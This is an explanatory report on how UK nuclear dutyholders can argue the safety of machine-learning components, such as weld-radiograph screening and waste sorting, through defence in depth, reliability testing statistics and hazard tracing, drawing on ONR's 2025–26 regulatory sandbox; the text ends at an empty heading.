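# AI components in safety and environmental cases: layers of protection and dependence on the AI

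## What is a safety or environmental case, and where does an AI component fit in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant or activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators in Great Britain must have one for any operation that could affect safety, and railways and other hazardous industries use safety cases too. An environmental case is a similar argument that the operator keeps discharges, waste and other effects on the environment under acceptable control.

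Operators now want to use AI in work that these cases cover, such as reading radiographs of welds or sorting radioactive waste. Any such AI will sometimes be wrong. If a later check or a physical barrier would stop the error, it may only waste time and money. Otherwise, avoiding harm depends on the AI being right. This is called reliance, or dependence, on the AI, and it affects how much damage an error can do and how much evidence the operator needs. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on two trial uses of machine learning, describes the problem in these terms.

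### The two cases and the law behind them

A case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the plant. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for the regulator's inspectors, treats the dutyholder as the main user of the case as well as its owner. The plant's operating limits, maintenance schedules, training requirements and emergency plans come from the finished case. If the argument depends on someone checking the AI's output, that check has to appear in the operating instructions and the training. Otherwise, the case does not match how the plant is run.

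A case uses arguments to connect claims to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the dutyholder can show to be true with suitable confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the evidence consists of facts such as calculations, test results, operating records and data on human performance. For a weld inspection that uses AI, the claim might be that no weld with an unacceptable flaw enters service. The argument might be that software screens every image and a radiographer re-reads some of them, and the evidence would be trial results for both. A reader needs the argument to see how the claim depends on the AI, because the trial results alone do not show what happens after the software misses a flaw.

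Two legal tests set the standard a case must meet. The safety test is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators use ALARP as shorthand for that duty. The dutyholder must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, repeats outer bounds for the test from older government guidance: a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

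The environmental test is "best available techniques" (BAT), which in UK regulation of radioactive substances means the state of the art. ONR explains that judging the state of the art involves considering comparable processes recently tried successfully, advances in scientific knowledge, economic feasibility, time limits for installation, and the nature and volume of the discharges. BAT changes as techniques improve, so an AI method that is unproven today could later become what regulators expect.

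In England, the Environment Agency regulates radioactive discharges and waste through permits, while ONR's principles cover only nuclear safety. The safety case and the environmental case must still be consistent with each other. One AI component can appear in both, and a wrong output that is serious in one may hardly matter in the other.

UK law in both fields largely sets goals for the dutyholder and leaves the method open. Inspectors often judge whether a proposal meets those goals by comparing it with established good practice, but there is little such practice for AI. ONR describes good practice in nuclear uses of AI as still emerging and not yet validated by extensive use. A dutyholder is therefore free to propose AI but has to build much of the argument from first principles. Earlier reviews summarised by ONR found the regulatory framework itself sound. Research for ONR in 2021 judged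 ONR's safety principles strong, though the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before it could be meaningfully applied to machine learning. A 2024 study for the Environment Agency found no significant problem with permit conditions.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. A layer of protection is any step, device or barrier that can stop an error from becoming harm, whether or not the AI works. ONR divides defence in depth for nuclear facilities into five levels, following SSR-2/1, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety requirements for nuclear power plant design.

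| Level | Aim | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, construction, maintenance and operation, with safety margins and quality standards |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation before it escalates | Control systems, indications, alarms, operating procedures |
| 3 | Control the faults that the design allows for, so that they do not become accidents | Safety measures, multiple barriers, fault procedures |
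| 4 | Control severe conditions that may go beyond the design, and limit their consequences | Accident management measures and procedures |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences of a significant release | Emergency response on and off the site |

If one level fails, the next should compensate for or correct the failure, and the levels should be independent where possible. ONR also wants effective barriers early in the sequence, so that there are few demands on the later ones.

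An AI component that inspects welds during construction works at level 1, as part of the quality control that keeps flawed parts out of the plant. If it misses a flaw, levels 2 to 5 remain, but their designers relied on welds being sound, so that those levels would rarely be needed. Waste sorting fits the table less well because its most important layers are steps in a workflow, such as a second measurement by a different instrument. ONR nonetheless describes both uses as part of an arrangement in which independent levels of protection would have to fail one after another before harm occurred.

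### The AI component and the system around it

The AI component is the trained model and its software. The system also includes the cameras or film that supply the images, the people who act on the output, the procedures they follow and the other equipment in the line. A safety case covers the whole system in its setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, quotes a standard definition under which the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". An accuracy figure for the component alone cannot show that. The same model could advise an expert in one workflow and make the decision alone in another, with identical error rates but very different results. For this reason, ONR expects dutyholders to reassess the safety case when they move an AI solution to a new use, and warns that experience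 from the old use may carry over poorly if the new one depends more on the AI.

The concept of operation records which of these roles the model has. It describes who or what does each step of a task, in what order, and who makes the final decision. In one application that ONR examined, software estimates how runny a waste sludge is and a qualified person then decides how far to fill the storage container, so a wrong estimate reaches a person before anything happens to the waste. In another, software divides weld radiographs into cleared and defective, and a radiographer looks at the cleared ones only periodically, so usually nobody will see a wrongly cleared radiograph.

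### The 2025–26 sandbox project

In regulatory sandboxing, regulators and industry work together through a realistic application of a new technology to find out what evidence it would need before wider deployment. ONR and the Environment Agency first tried this with AI in 2023. Their report on the pilot, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers AI that uses plant data to support claims about structural integrity and AI that controls a robot in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material.

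The second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 on a government grant of £261,028 (ONR, 2025). Part of the project's purpose was to speed up the use of AI and to shift attention from applications with little autonomy or safety significance to applications with more of both, according to its funding proposal, ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). Before the workshops began, the proposal had already listed defence in depth through independent safeguards as one possible sign that an application was ready for regulators to consider.

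ONR led the work, and three other regulators joined it: the Environment Agency, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety in general. Four dutyholders brought examples. The weld radiographs came from Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, and the waste applications came from Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services. ONR counted more than 20 participants from ten organisations.

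For each of the two use cases, the participants first held two-hour online workshops to settle what the partners wanted and what evidence they would need. They refined the problem and picked topics for closer study in half-day online "sprint" sessions. They then held one-day meetings in person, where they worked through parts of an assurance case and compared the AI with conventional methods in terms of ALARP and BAT. A separate session introduced AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

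The in-person meetings used a mock assurance case, a fragment of the kind of case that a dutyholder would have to write. ONR lists its three claims:

1. The requirements are sufficiently defined for the system.
2. The system meets the requirements initially.
3. The system meets the requirements in the future.

The 2023 pilot had used a fuller version by the consultancy Adelard. The diagram in ONR and the Environment Agency's report shows how the claims combine. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound, and the argument replaces it with a set of requirements. The top claim follows if meeting the requirements implies that the system is acceptable, and if the system meets them at the start and later on.

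The weak point is the list of requirements. ONR observes that AI can fail in less predictable ways than traditional software and that its behaviour cannot always be fully defined in advance. It adds that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. A system could therefore fully satisfy the second and third claims even if the list omits an important failure. The third claim needs work even when the model never changes, because the images or measurements it receives may drift away from those it was trained on.

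All the applications used supervised machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled and the trained model then assigns labels to new data. The project considered only models that do a single task and stop learning once training ends. ONR gives a practical reason for this restriction, which is that a person can check whether a model has found a defect in a radiograph more easily than they can validate a generative model with many purposes. Because of this restriction, the findings provide little evidence about language models or systems that keep learning in service.

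### What the project found about the role of the AI

The central finding is that dutyholders should balance the benefits of an AI system against the risk and consequences of its particular use, considering the whole system rather than the model alone. ONR says the AI component's role depends on the concept of operation, including how people supervise the AI's task; the requirements for what the AI system must do and how well; and the claims made in the safety or environmental case, particularly whether another layer of defence in depth exists.

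ONR found that machine learning did not play a significant role in the overall concept of operation in some of the project's use cases. Other steps in the workflow partly mitigated the consequences of its failures, "reducing the safety reliance on the AI component". ONR establishes that the skills a dutyholder needs and the controls it applies should be in proportion to how much the system depends on the AI. However, ONR does not identify these use cases, quantify the reduction in reliance, or provide a scale on which a dutyholder could place its own system.

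The finding matters because the alternative, proving that the AI component is good enough on its own, is often not feasible. ONR reports that a second commissioned study, also from April 2026, could not identify a suitable way to assure safety and security where failure of the AI would have significant consequences. The same study concluded that operators could successfully deploy AI in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combined it with non-AI technologies.

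ONR states that its report "does not represent a formal regulatory position". An independent team will judge any real application, and the project partners gave only limited input to the text because of the short timescale. ONR reports that the project found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but this does not show that any of the systems is safe enough to use. For the sludge application, the developers had not yet assembled the training data.

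Some of the guidance related to the April report has changed since its publication. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced in June that a single guide, TAG-001, had replaced two earlier guides on safety cases, including the one the report cites. ONR opened a consultation on its revised safety assessment principles in July, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) says the final version is expected in December 2026. ONR (2026) intends to update the part on tolerable risk after a government expert panel reports. Under both TAG-001 and the draft principles, dutyholders should be open about any AI used to help write or analyse a safety case, which is separate from AI used in the plant. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that ONR and the Environment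 Agency told ministers in September how they would speed up the licensing of new nuclear technologies. For the sandbox, ONR aims to produce a handbook on running such projects in late 2026 and to review the use cases' progress with its partners in early 2027.

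## How much reliability can be claimed for the AI component itself?

The simplest safety case would rest on the AI component alone. If an operator could show that weld-screening software misses fewer than one flawed weld in 10,000, it would matter much less how carefully a radiographer checked the films the software cleared. Engineers call this miss rate the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component or layer fails when it is needed. In this example, the software is needed when a weld is flawed, and it fails if it clears that weld.

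Operators make reliability claims for valves and, with more effort, for conventional software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), part of the research that ONR commissioned, concludes that an AI component cannot at present match the reliability of conventional software. Adelard regards the obstacles to matching it as effectively insurmountable with current technology for all but the simplest applications.

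### Requirements, faults and the gaps between tests

Assurance of conventional software starts from a specification that gives the correct response to every input. Engineers trace each requirement through the design into the code and look for places where the code departs from it. As Adelard points out, a developer who could write such a specification for a task like recognising objects could probably do the task without AI. The written requirement for a weld reader is no more specific than "find unacceptable flaws", and the labelled radiographs supply the detail. In practice the training data becomes the specification, and it may differ from what the designer meant. If the data contains few examples of one kind of flaw, engineers cannot find that gap by checking the written requirement.

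Errors are also hard to trace and remove. In conventional software, a programmer can usually trace a wrong output to a line of code, but a neural network has numerical weights, and it is often meaningless to attribute a failure to particular ones. To correct an error, the developer has to change the data or the training method and retrain the model. Retraining alters its behaviour on every input, including those it used to get right, so the correction may well introduce new errors.

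Neither conventional software nor a trained model can be tested on every input. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, because they know the software behaves predictably in between. With a trained model, they may not know where the boundaries are, and the model can fail far from any of them. A thousand correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the model will be correct on an input that lies between two of the tested ones.

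A model that has stopped learning gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic in principle. Because nobody can list the inputs that cause them, Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, gives the example of a classifier that recognises traffic lights 80% of the time. The classifier gives the same result every time for any one image, so the 80% describes a set of images, and a different set could give a different figure.

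Better explanations of what a model does would help support a reliability claim, but they would not be enough. The 2021 study distinguishes understanding why a system took an action from understanding it well enough to predict what it will do next, and a reliability claim needs the second. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project similarly concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's news report *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

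### The two legs of UK justification

UK nuclear regulators expect the justification for a computer-based safety system to have two parts, production excellence and independent confidence building. Production excellence is "a demonstration of excellence in all aspects of production", from the initial specification to the commissioned system. It includes design to accepted standards, modern quality management and a test programme that checks every system function. Independent confidence building is a separate and thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. Independent assessors examine the finished product, how the developers made it and the tests they ran.

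Production excellence works because each stage of development catches faults left by the stage before. Adelard sees two obstacles to this for AI. First, good practice is unsettled, because development is experimental and changes so fast that any standard would soon be out of date. Second, following even an ideal standard would help less, because a trained model lacks the steps that normally carry the designer's intent into the code, so a well-run project can still produce a model with unknown errors.

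The independent assessors face the same difficulty. They can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program around the model is free of certain run-time errors, but this doesn't show whether the model recognises a flaw. To assess the learned behaviour, they often have little beyond black-box testing, which means supplying inputs and checking outputs. ONR's principles call for "complete, and preferably diverse, checking of the finally validated production software", and the 2021 study for ONR raised the question of how to achieve this with so many possible inputs.

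The same study found that ONR's guidance on what each leg proves can be read in several ways, a problem that predates AI. Each leg alone might be meant to show that the software is fit for purpose, or production excellence might make the main case while the independent work looks for weaknesses in it. There is also little theory for converting good results from a particular technique into a probability of failure. For conventional software, the experts who write standards can rely on experience of past systems instead, but they have little such experience with AI.

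Two legs of an argument add the most confidence when their weaknesses differ. For a trained model, the lack of a specification weakens both legs, so the second adds less confidence than it would for conventional software.

### What failure-free tests can prove

Much of the weight then falls on testing, where simple arithmetic shows how much evidence a claim needs. Suppose that a component fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and that the tests are independent of one another and representative of real demands. The component passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

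(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure probability to be shown, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

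The top row corresponds to the sandbox target for weld inspection, a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure probability requires ten times as many tests.

A test counts only if it places a demand on the component. For a test of whether the component misses flaws, the demand is a flawed weld, so 3,000 ordinary radiographs do not count as 3,000 tests. If one weld in 100 were flawed, an operator would need about 300,000 production radiographs to get 3,000 of flawed welds. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because at that flaw rate software that cleared every weld would be 99% accurate but miss every flaw. ONR notes that flawed examples are scarce in weld inspection because manufacturing quality is high, and suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic data. Either would ease the shortage, but the operator would have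 to show that the substitute data resembles radiographs of the real welds.

A test set can also lack normal cases. In the weld application, the developers train and test their models on images of each defect type, with no images of normal welds in either set. Such a test can measure how often the software misses flaws, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

A component also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. Software with a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing the 2,995 tests needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000 without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer whose model fails might retrain it and repeat the same tests, but the second run is weaker evidence because the first results have shaped the model.

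Some of the sandbox applications are nowhere near this range. The model that picks out items of waste currently detects about 80% of them, and the sludge model's preliminary aim is to characterise two in three drops correctly. A few dozen tests would be enough to rule out a strong reliability claim for components like these.

### What "independent" and "representative" demand

A representative test set has the same mix of inputs as the plant will produce, including weld types, flaw sizes, image quality and abnormal conditions. Engineers call this mix the operational profile. A change in the profile changes the failure probability, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of unusual ones. When 1% of inputs are unusual, it fails about 0.3% of the time. If an ageing camera raises the unusual share to 5%, it fails about 1.1% of the time.

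Developers often split one data set into a part for training and a part for testing. Adelard accepts the result as evidence that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended in service, because both parts have the same deficiencies. One of its examples is a medical model that learns to recognise the name of the hospital on an image, because most of the positive cases came from there. The model would use the same shortcut to score well on held-out images from that collection, so testing it on thousands of them would give a very small value of 3/*n* and a false claim of reliability.

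Rare conditions need to be tested separately. A representative sample of normal operation contains few plant faults or sensor failures, although the AI often matters most when these occur. Testers can add more examples of them, but the total number of failures in the test then no longer gives the overall failure probability. They then have to bound the failure probability for each condition and weight each bound by how often the condition occurs. To claim a miss rate of 1 in 100 separately for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, an operator would need to test the AI on 299 welds with each kind of flaw, or 897 in all, with no misses.

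Test results on images can easily fail to be independent. The 2021 study for ONR includes results for a video pedestrian tracker that missed about 24% of individual appearances and lost about 22% of the pedestrians for more than 80% of their time in view. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the tracker would miss a person in at least nine out of ten frames only about once in 40,000 cases. Evidently the software tends to miss the same people repeatedly. Ten images of one weld may likewise provide little more evidence than one test.

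Every test also needs a known correct answer. In most applications a person must label the input or review the output, which Adelard considers impractical on a large scale. People also make mistakes, so if radiographers supply the labels, a flaw that both they and the model miss counts as a success.

The count applies only to one trained model and one operational profile. According to Adelard, even a change in the order of the training data can significantly alter the resulting model, so a retrained version has to restart the count from zero. New film or a new camera can also void the count by changing the inputs. ONR considers that not every change needs complete revalidation, but the operator would still have to show which of the old results apply.

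An operator that rents a model from a supplier might not know that its test results no longer apply. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers of large language models can update them without notice. The sandbox applications avoid this problem because they use fixed models that the dutyholders develop in-house.

### Why a confidence score is not a failure probability

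Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but "98% confident" does not necessarily mean a 2% chance of error. Often the model learns to produce the score in the same way as it learns to produce the answer. In other designs, the software calculates the score from the model's outputs on similar inputs. In both cases, gaps in the data can affect the score as well as the answer. Adelard finds little evidence of how such scores relate to the probability of being correct and advises operators not to rely on them.

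A score of 98% would be a true probability if 2% of the outputs that received it in service were wrong. An operator can check this by counting errors, but the evidence is then the count rather than the score, and the rule of three applies. To show that outputs scored 99.9% are wrong no more than once in 1,000, the operator needs about 3,000 of them without an error. The result holds only while the kinds of input stay the same, and a model can give a high score to an input unlike anything in its training data.

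Scores may still help people decide where to look. ONR says that showing how uncertain an output is helps people trust it to the right degree, and a low score could move a radiograph to the front of the review queue. That use is easier to defend in a safety case, provided the case does not also assume that high-scoring outputs are correct.

### Attempts to put a number on AI failure

Several researchers have tried to learn more from a limited number of tests. The 2021 study for ONR recommended conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what engineers already believe about a system from how its developers built it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full distribution for the failure probability before testing begins. The conservative version needs only part of one, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. It then assumes the least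 favourable distribution consistent with that partial information.

Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. The simple count requires 2,995 failure-free tests. Starting from that 90% belief reduces the number to about 830, but an operator with only 50% starting confidence needs about 3,270. The saving comes entirely from the starting belief, and for an AI component, much of the support for that belief would have to come from the development record, where production excellence is weak.

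Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's reliability using its operational profile, which describes how likely different inputs are in service. Their method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and weights those error rates by the operational profile. The sum is an estimate of the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input, and the method can put confidence bounds on it.

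Unlike plain testing, this method accounts for the possibility that a model is right at a test point and wrong on inputs very close to it. Dong and colleagues applied it to benchmark data, simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The method still requires a good estimate of the profile, and it assumes that inputs within a small region share the same correct label. An operator would need to justify that assumption for radiographs, where a faint line may separate an acceptable weld from an unacceptable one.

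The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that there is currently no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They also state that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety. The paper sets out shared principles and is neither guidance nor a requirement.

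Taken literally, the statement conflicts with the rule of three, which does produce a number. But that number depends on the tests being independent and representative, and the regulators probably mean that they know of no accepted way to establish this for AI components in general. The arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can justify these assumptions.

Some more recent work relies less on absolute figures. Lee and colleagues describe AI systems that have no stable correct answer to test against, so developers argue that the new system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This may be easier to support, although the older system may never have been formally assessed either. The comparison does not provide a failure probability that a nuclear engineer could enter into the plant's risk analysis.

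Adelard argued in 2026 that the justification should centre on the complete system. The dutyholder should show that the system can tolerate the AI's failures, or can detect them, limit their effects and recover. The component still has to meet a minimum standard, because a model that is nearly always wrong, or worse than the existing method, is unlikely to be suitable however well the system contains its errors. Adelard advises dutyholders to specify the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance. The limit might be stricter for large flaws than for small ones, and for misses than for false alarms. No AI component will meet a requirement to find every flaw.

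A modest reliability claim is possible for a narrow, fixed model. A few hundred flawed welds could support a claimed miss rate of about 1 in 100, if they are independent, reliably labelled and typical of those in production. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 such welds, and the operator would have to keep the model and the inputs stable while collecting them, which is rarely realistic where flaws are scarce.

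In April 2026, ONR reported early signs that, with the right system architecture and approach to safety, dutyholders may be able to show that AI is safe enough in some applications. The remark is about whole systems that contain AI, so it is compatible with Adelard's view of the component. ONR does not identify the applications or give a failure probability that a dutyholder could assume for the AI in them.

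## How do you find out how much depends on the AI?

If nobody can show that an AI component is reliable enough on its own, the dutyholder has to find out what happens when it is wrong. A simple way is to trace its errors through the workflow:

1. Draw the workflow, including every person, machine and document that handles the AI's output.
2. List each output and the ways it can be wrong, late or absent.
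3. For each of these, assume the worst credible output.
4. Follow that output step by step until something stops it or harm occurs.
5. Record what stopped it.

If nothing would prevent an error in an AI's output from causing harm, safety depends heavily on the AI getting that output right. The steps for finding out how much depends on the AI come from ordinary hazard analysis, but an AI component makes some of them harder.

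### Tracing an error

Adelard advises dutyholders to draw the people, sensors, linked systems and data sources as well as the software, and to show where information flows and who makes each decision. In a waste-sorting line, a drawing of the technology alone would leave out much of the protection, which people provide. Adelard also includes the training data, since an error there can affect many outputs at once. The boundaries between parts need particular care because the same output may mean different things on each side. Software might label a weld "clear" when it has found no flaw, and the next person might take the label to mean that the weld has none.

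Hazard analysts normally use a component's design to work out how it can fail. They cannot do this with a trained model, because nobody can list the inputs that will cause an error. The possible outputs are often much easier to list. Software that sorts weld radiographs, for example, can clear a weld, reject it or give no answer. For numerical outputs, engineers can look for errors using prompts such as "more" and "less", as they do in conventional hazard studies. Adelard adds that slight noise in the input can make an AI's output swing back and forth while the plant is steady. Software that summarises plant data may leave out something critical, which is harder to notice than a false statement. For software that writes free text, the list of possible errors will never be complete.

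In the third step, the analyst assumes that the AI will fail wherever its failure could have significant consequences. Participants in the 2023 pilot concluded that the analyst should set the probability of such a failure to 1, according to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. This deliberately pessimistic assumption takes the AI out of the calculation, so that the analyst can see what other protection there is.

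The worst credible output is rarely the most extreme one, because an operator would probably reject an impossible reading. Adelard warns that a wrong but highly plausible output may show no sign of being wrong. Software that misses a flaw in one weld may also miss the same kind of flaw in every similar weld, and CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that an AI system installed at several reactors could fail at all of them from a common cause. The analyst should therefore trace a batch of errors as well as a single one.

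The following table applies the procedure to two of the sandbox applications. The errors and their consequences are illustrative.

| AI output | Worst credible error | What happens next | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld cleared | The weld has an unacceptable flaw, as do others like it | Most cleared radiographs get no second look | The radiographer's periodic check, if it includes one of these welds |
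| Weld rejected | The weld is sound | Someone repairs it needlessly and may introduce a flaw | A person who checks the radiograph before ordering the repair |
| Weld result late | The result arrives after the weld has entered service | The plant runs with an uninspected weld | A rule that no weld enters service without a result |
| No weld result | The software stops working | Inspection waits | A radiographer reads the film |
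| Sludge estimate | The value is plausible but wrong | A qualified person uses it to decide how far to fill a container | That person, if they have other information about the sludge |

The safety case has to establish the conditions that several entries in the last column depend on. For each barrier, the analyst should record whether it would still work if the AI had failed, how often it would have to act, and which operating instruction requires it. The table also shows why one overall rating of reliance can mislead. The weld application depends heavily on the AI when the AI clears a weld, but hardly at all when the AI gives no result, if a radiographer is available.

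A trace covers only what is in the drawing. Adelard says a trained model's opacity undermines any claim to have found every hazard. It recommends modelling the system from several viewpoints and deciding in advance when to repeat the analysis. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest a separate hazard analysis for each way of deploying the AI, and want the analysis to cover unintended effects such as loss of skills. For example, a radiographer who can take over from the software today may be less able to do so after several years of reading few films.

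### Charts and scales

A full trace takes time, so several organisations have published quicker ways to rank uses of AI. The Canadian, British and American regulators use a chart with two axes. One axis is the significance of an AI failure for safety or security. The other is the AI's autonomy, which runs from helping a person decide to acting with little or no human involvement. Together they divide AI uses into four regions:

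- Region one: low significance and low autonomy
- Region two: low significance and high autonomy
- Region three: high significance and low autonomy
- Region four: high significance and high autonomy

The regulators distinguish regions three and four by whether someone can check the AI's output before anyone acts on it. AI that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system falls in region three, because the engineers have time to check its output. An error they miss could still be serious, so the regulators expect a robust checking process. AI that optimises control or protection of the plant may fall in region four. A person might be able to check its output in principle, but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to deal with its failures.

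This test is only about whether a check is possible, and a workflow may not include one. There is normally plenty of time to re-read a weld radiograph, which suggests region three. But if nobody looks at most of the cleared radiographs, a missed flaw can go as far as it would in region four. The regulators don't claim that the chart can quantify risk. ONR used it in the sandbox to describe the project's direction, from the low-significance, low-autonomy corner towards the centre.

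Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the UK civil nuclear sector, divides autonomy into four levels and gives each a relative risk.

| Level | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that people may use in a decision | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions, such as moving one actuator, which an operator can veto | Medium |
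| Full autonomy | Plans complex actions across several systems with little oversight | High |

Adelard cautions that AI at the first two levels could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. Some systems also don't fit a single level. For example, a software label on a radiograph of a weld is advice under Adelard's definition only if a person accepts it. If the software clears a weld and nobody reviews the image, it has in effect made the decision.

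A second table in the *Route Map* rates risk by a failure's impact on safety functions and whether the failure is detectable. If the impact would be significant, Adelard rates the risk as medium when the failure is detectable and high when it is not. If the impact would be minor, the risk is low when the failure is detectable and medium when it is not. If there would be no impact, the risk is low either way. The table leaves out how often failures happen because that is hard to estimate for AI. Adelard acknowledges that a system may be difficult to place in the table before a full hazard analysis, so the table cannot replace the trace.

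Technical report TR 5469:2024, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, takes a different approach. It gives an example of a scale based on where the AI sits in relation to an electrical, electronic or programmable safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Where the AI is used |
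|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | In the safety system, where it cannot make automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Only in developing the safety system, where the resulting function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it |
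| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

TR 5469 combines these levels with three classes of AI technology. Developers can assure Class I using existing functional safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. The usage levels suit AI in or around a reactor's protection system, but software that inspects welds does not obviously fit any of them, because a weld is not an electronic safety system.

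ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, also titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 is to contain requirements. Part 3 gives application examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, again covers AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect against AI errors, and AI used in design.

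Nuclear engineers have a scale that predates AI. They categorise each safety function by its importance and then classify equipment by its role in delivering that function. In UK practice, Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, and Class 1 equipment is the principal means of performing them. Categories B and C and Classes 2 and 3 cover lesser roles. Design and testing have to be most rigorous for Class 1 and least rigorous for Class 3.

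The three regulators say an AI tool's classification will depend partly on whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. Software that writes control code can introduce a fault, whereas the main concern with a weld reader is that it will miss one. But classification starts from the safety functions that engineers have identified, so an AI with no assigned safety function may receive little scrutiny even if its errors can affect safety.

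### Three claims a case can make

Once the trace is complete, the dutyholder has to argue that the result is acceptable. Adelard identifies three claims for this purpose.

The dutyholder can claim that failure of the AI is tolerable, meaning that the plant remains safe even when it uses a wrong output, so nothing else has to detect the error. To prove this, the dutyholder needs to know every possible output and show that all of them are safe, including every combination of values if the AI sets several control parameters. Adelard thinks this is likely to be feasible only for simple outputs or for systems with physical constraints, such as a robot confined to an area where it cannot cause harm.

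The dutyholder can also support this claim by showing that the AI is independent of the safety functions. The argument has to include the people who read the AI's output. AI that looks for patterns in plant logs may be unable to shut anything down, but an engineer could act on a wrong diagnosis it gives.

Even a successful proof shows only that the risk is tolerable. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be safe if every number it could produce were safe. To meet the ALARP test, the dutyholder still has to show that the AI is preferable to conventional alternatives.

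The dutyholder may instead claim that the AI's error could cause a hazard, but that other parts of the system would prevent it. The dutyholder then has to show that a device or person would detect the error or block its effects in time. There must also be a way to recover, either by putting the plant in a safe state or by handing the task to another system or a person. Adelard expects that a person will usually take over, because a conventional system able to do the whole task would probably have been chosen instead of the AI. This claim moves much of the reliance from the AI to the other parts, which need their own evidence of reliability and independence.

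The remaining claim is that the AI removes greater risks than it creates. The three regulators give the example of a robot that takes over hazardous glovebox work. The risk that it damages the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to operators. The dutyholder has to establish the size of both risks and show that the remaining risk is ALARP. This claim also needs good evidence that the AI does its job, because the benefit depends on it.

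Adelard expects dutyholders to use different claims for different hazards in the same system. In the weld application, a missing result might be tolerable because it only causes delay. For missed flaws, the dutyholder would have to rely on the radiographer's checks and justify the risk from flaws those checks do not catch.

### An AI with no safety function

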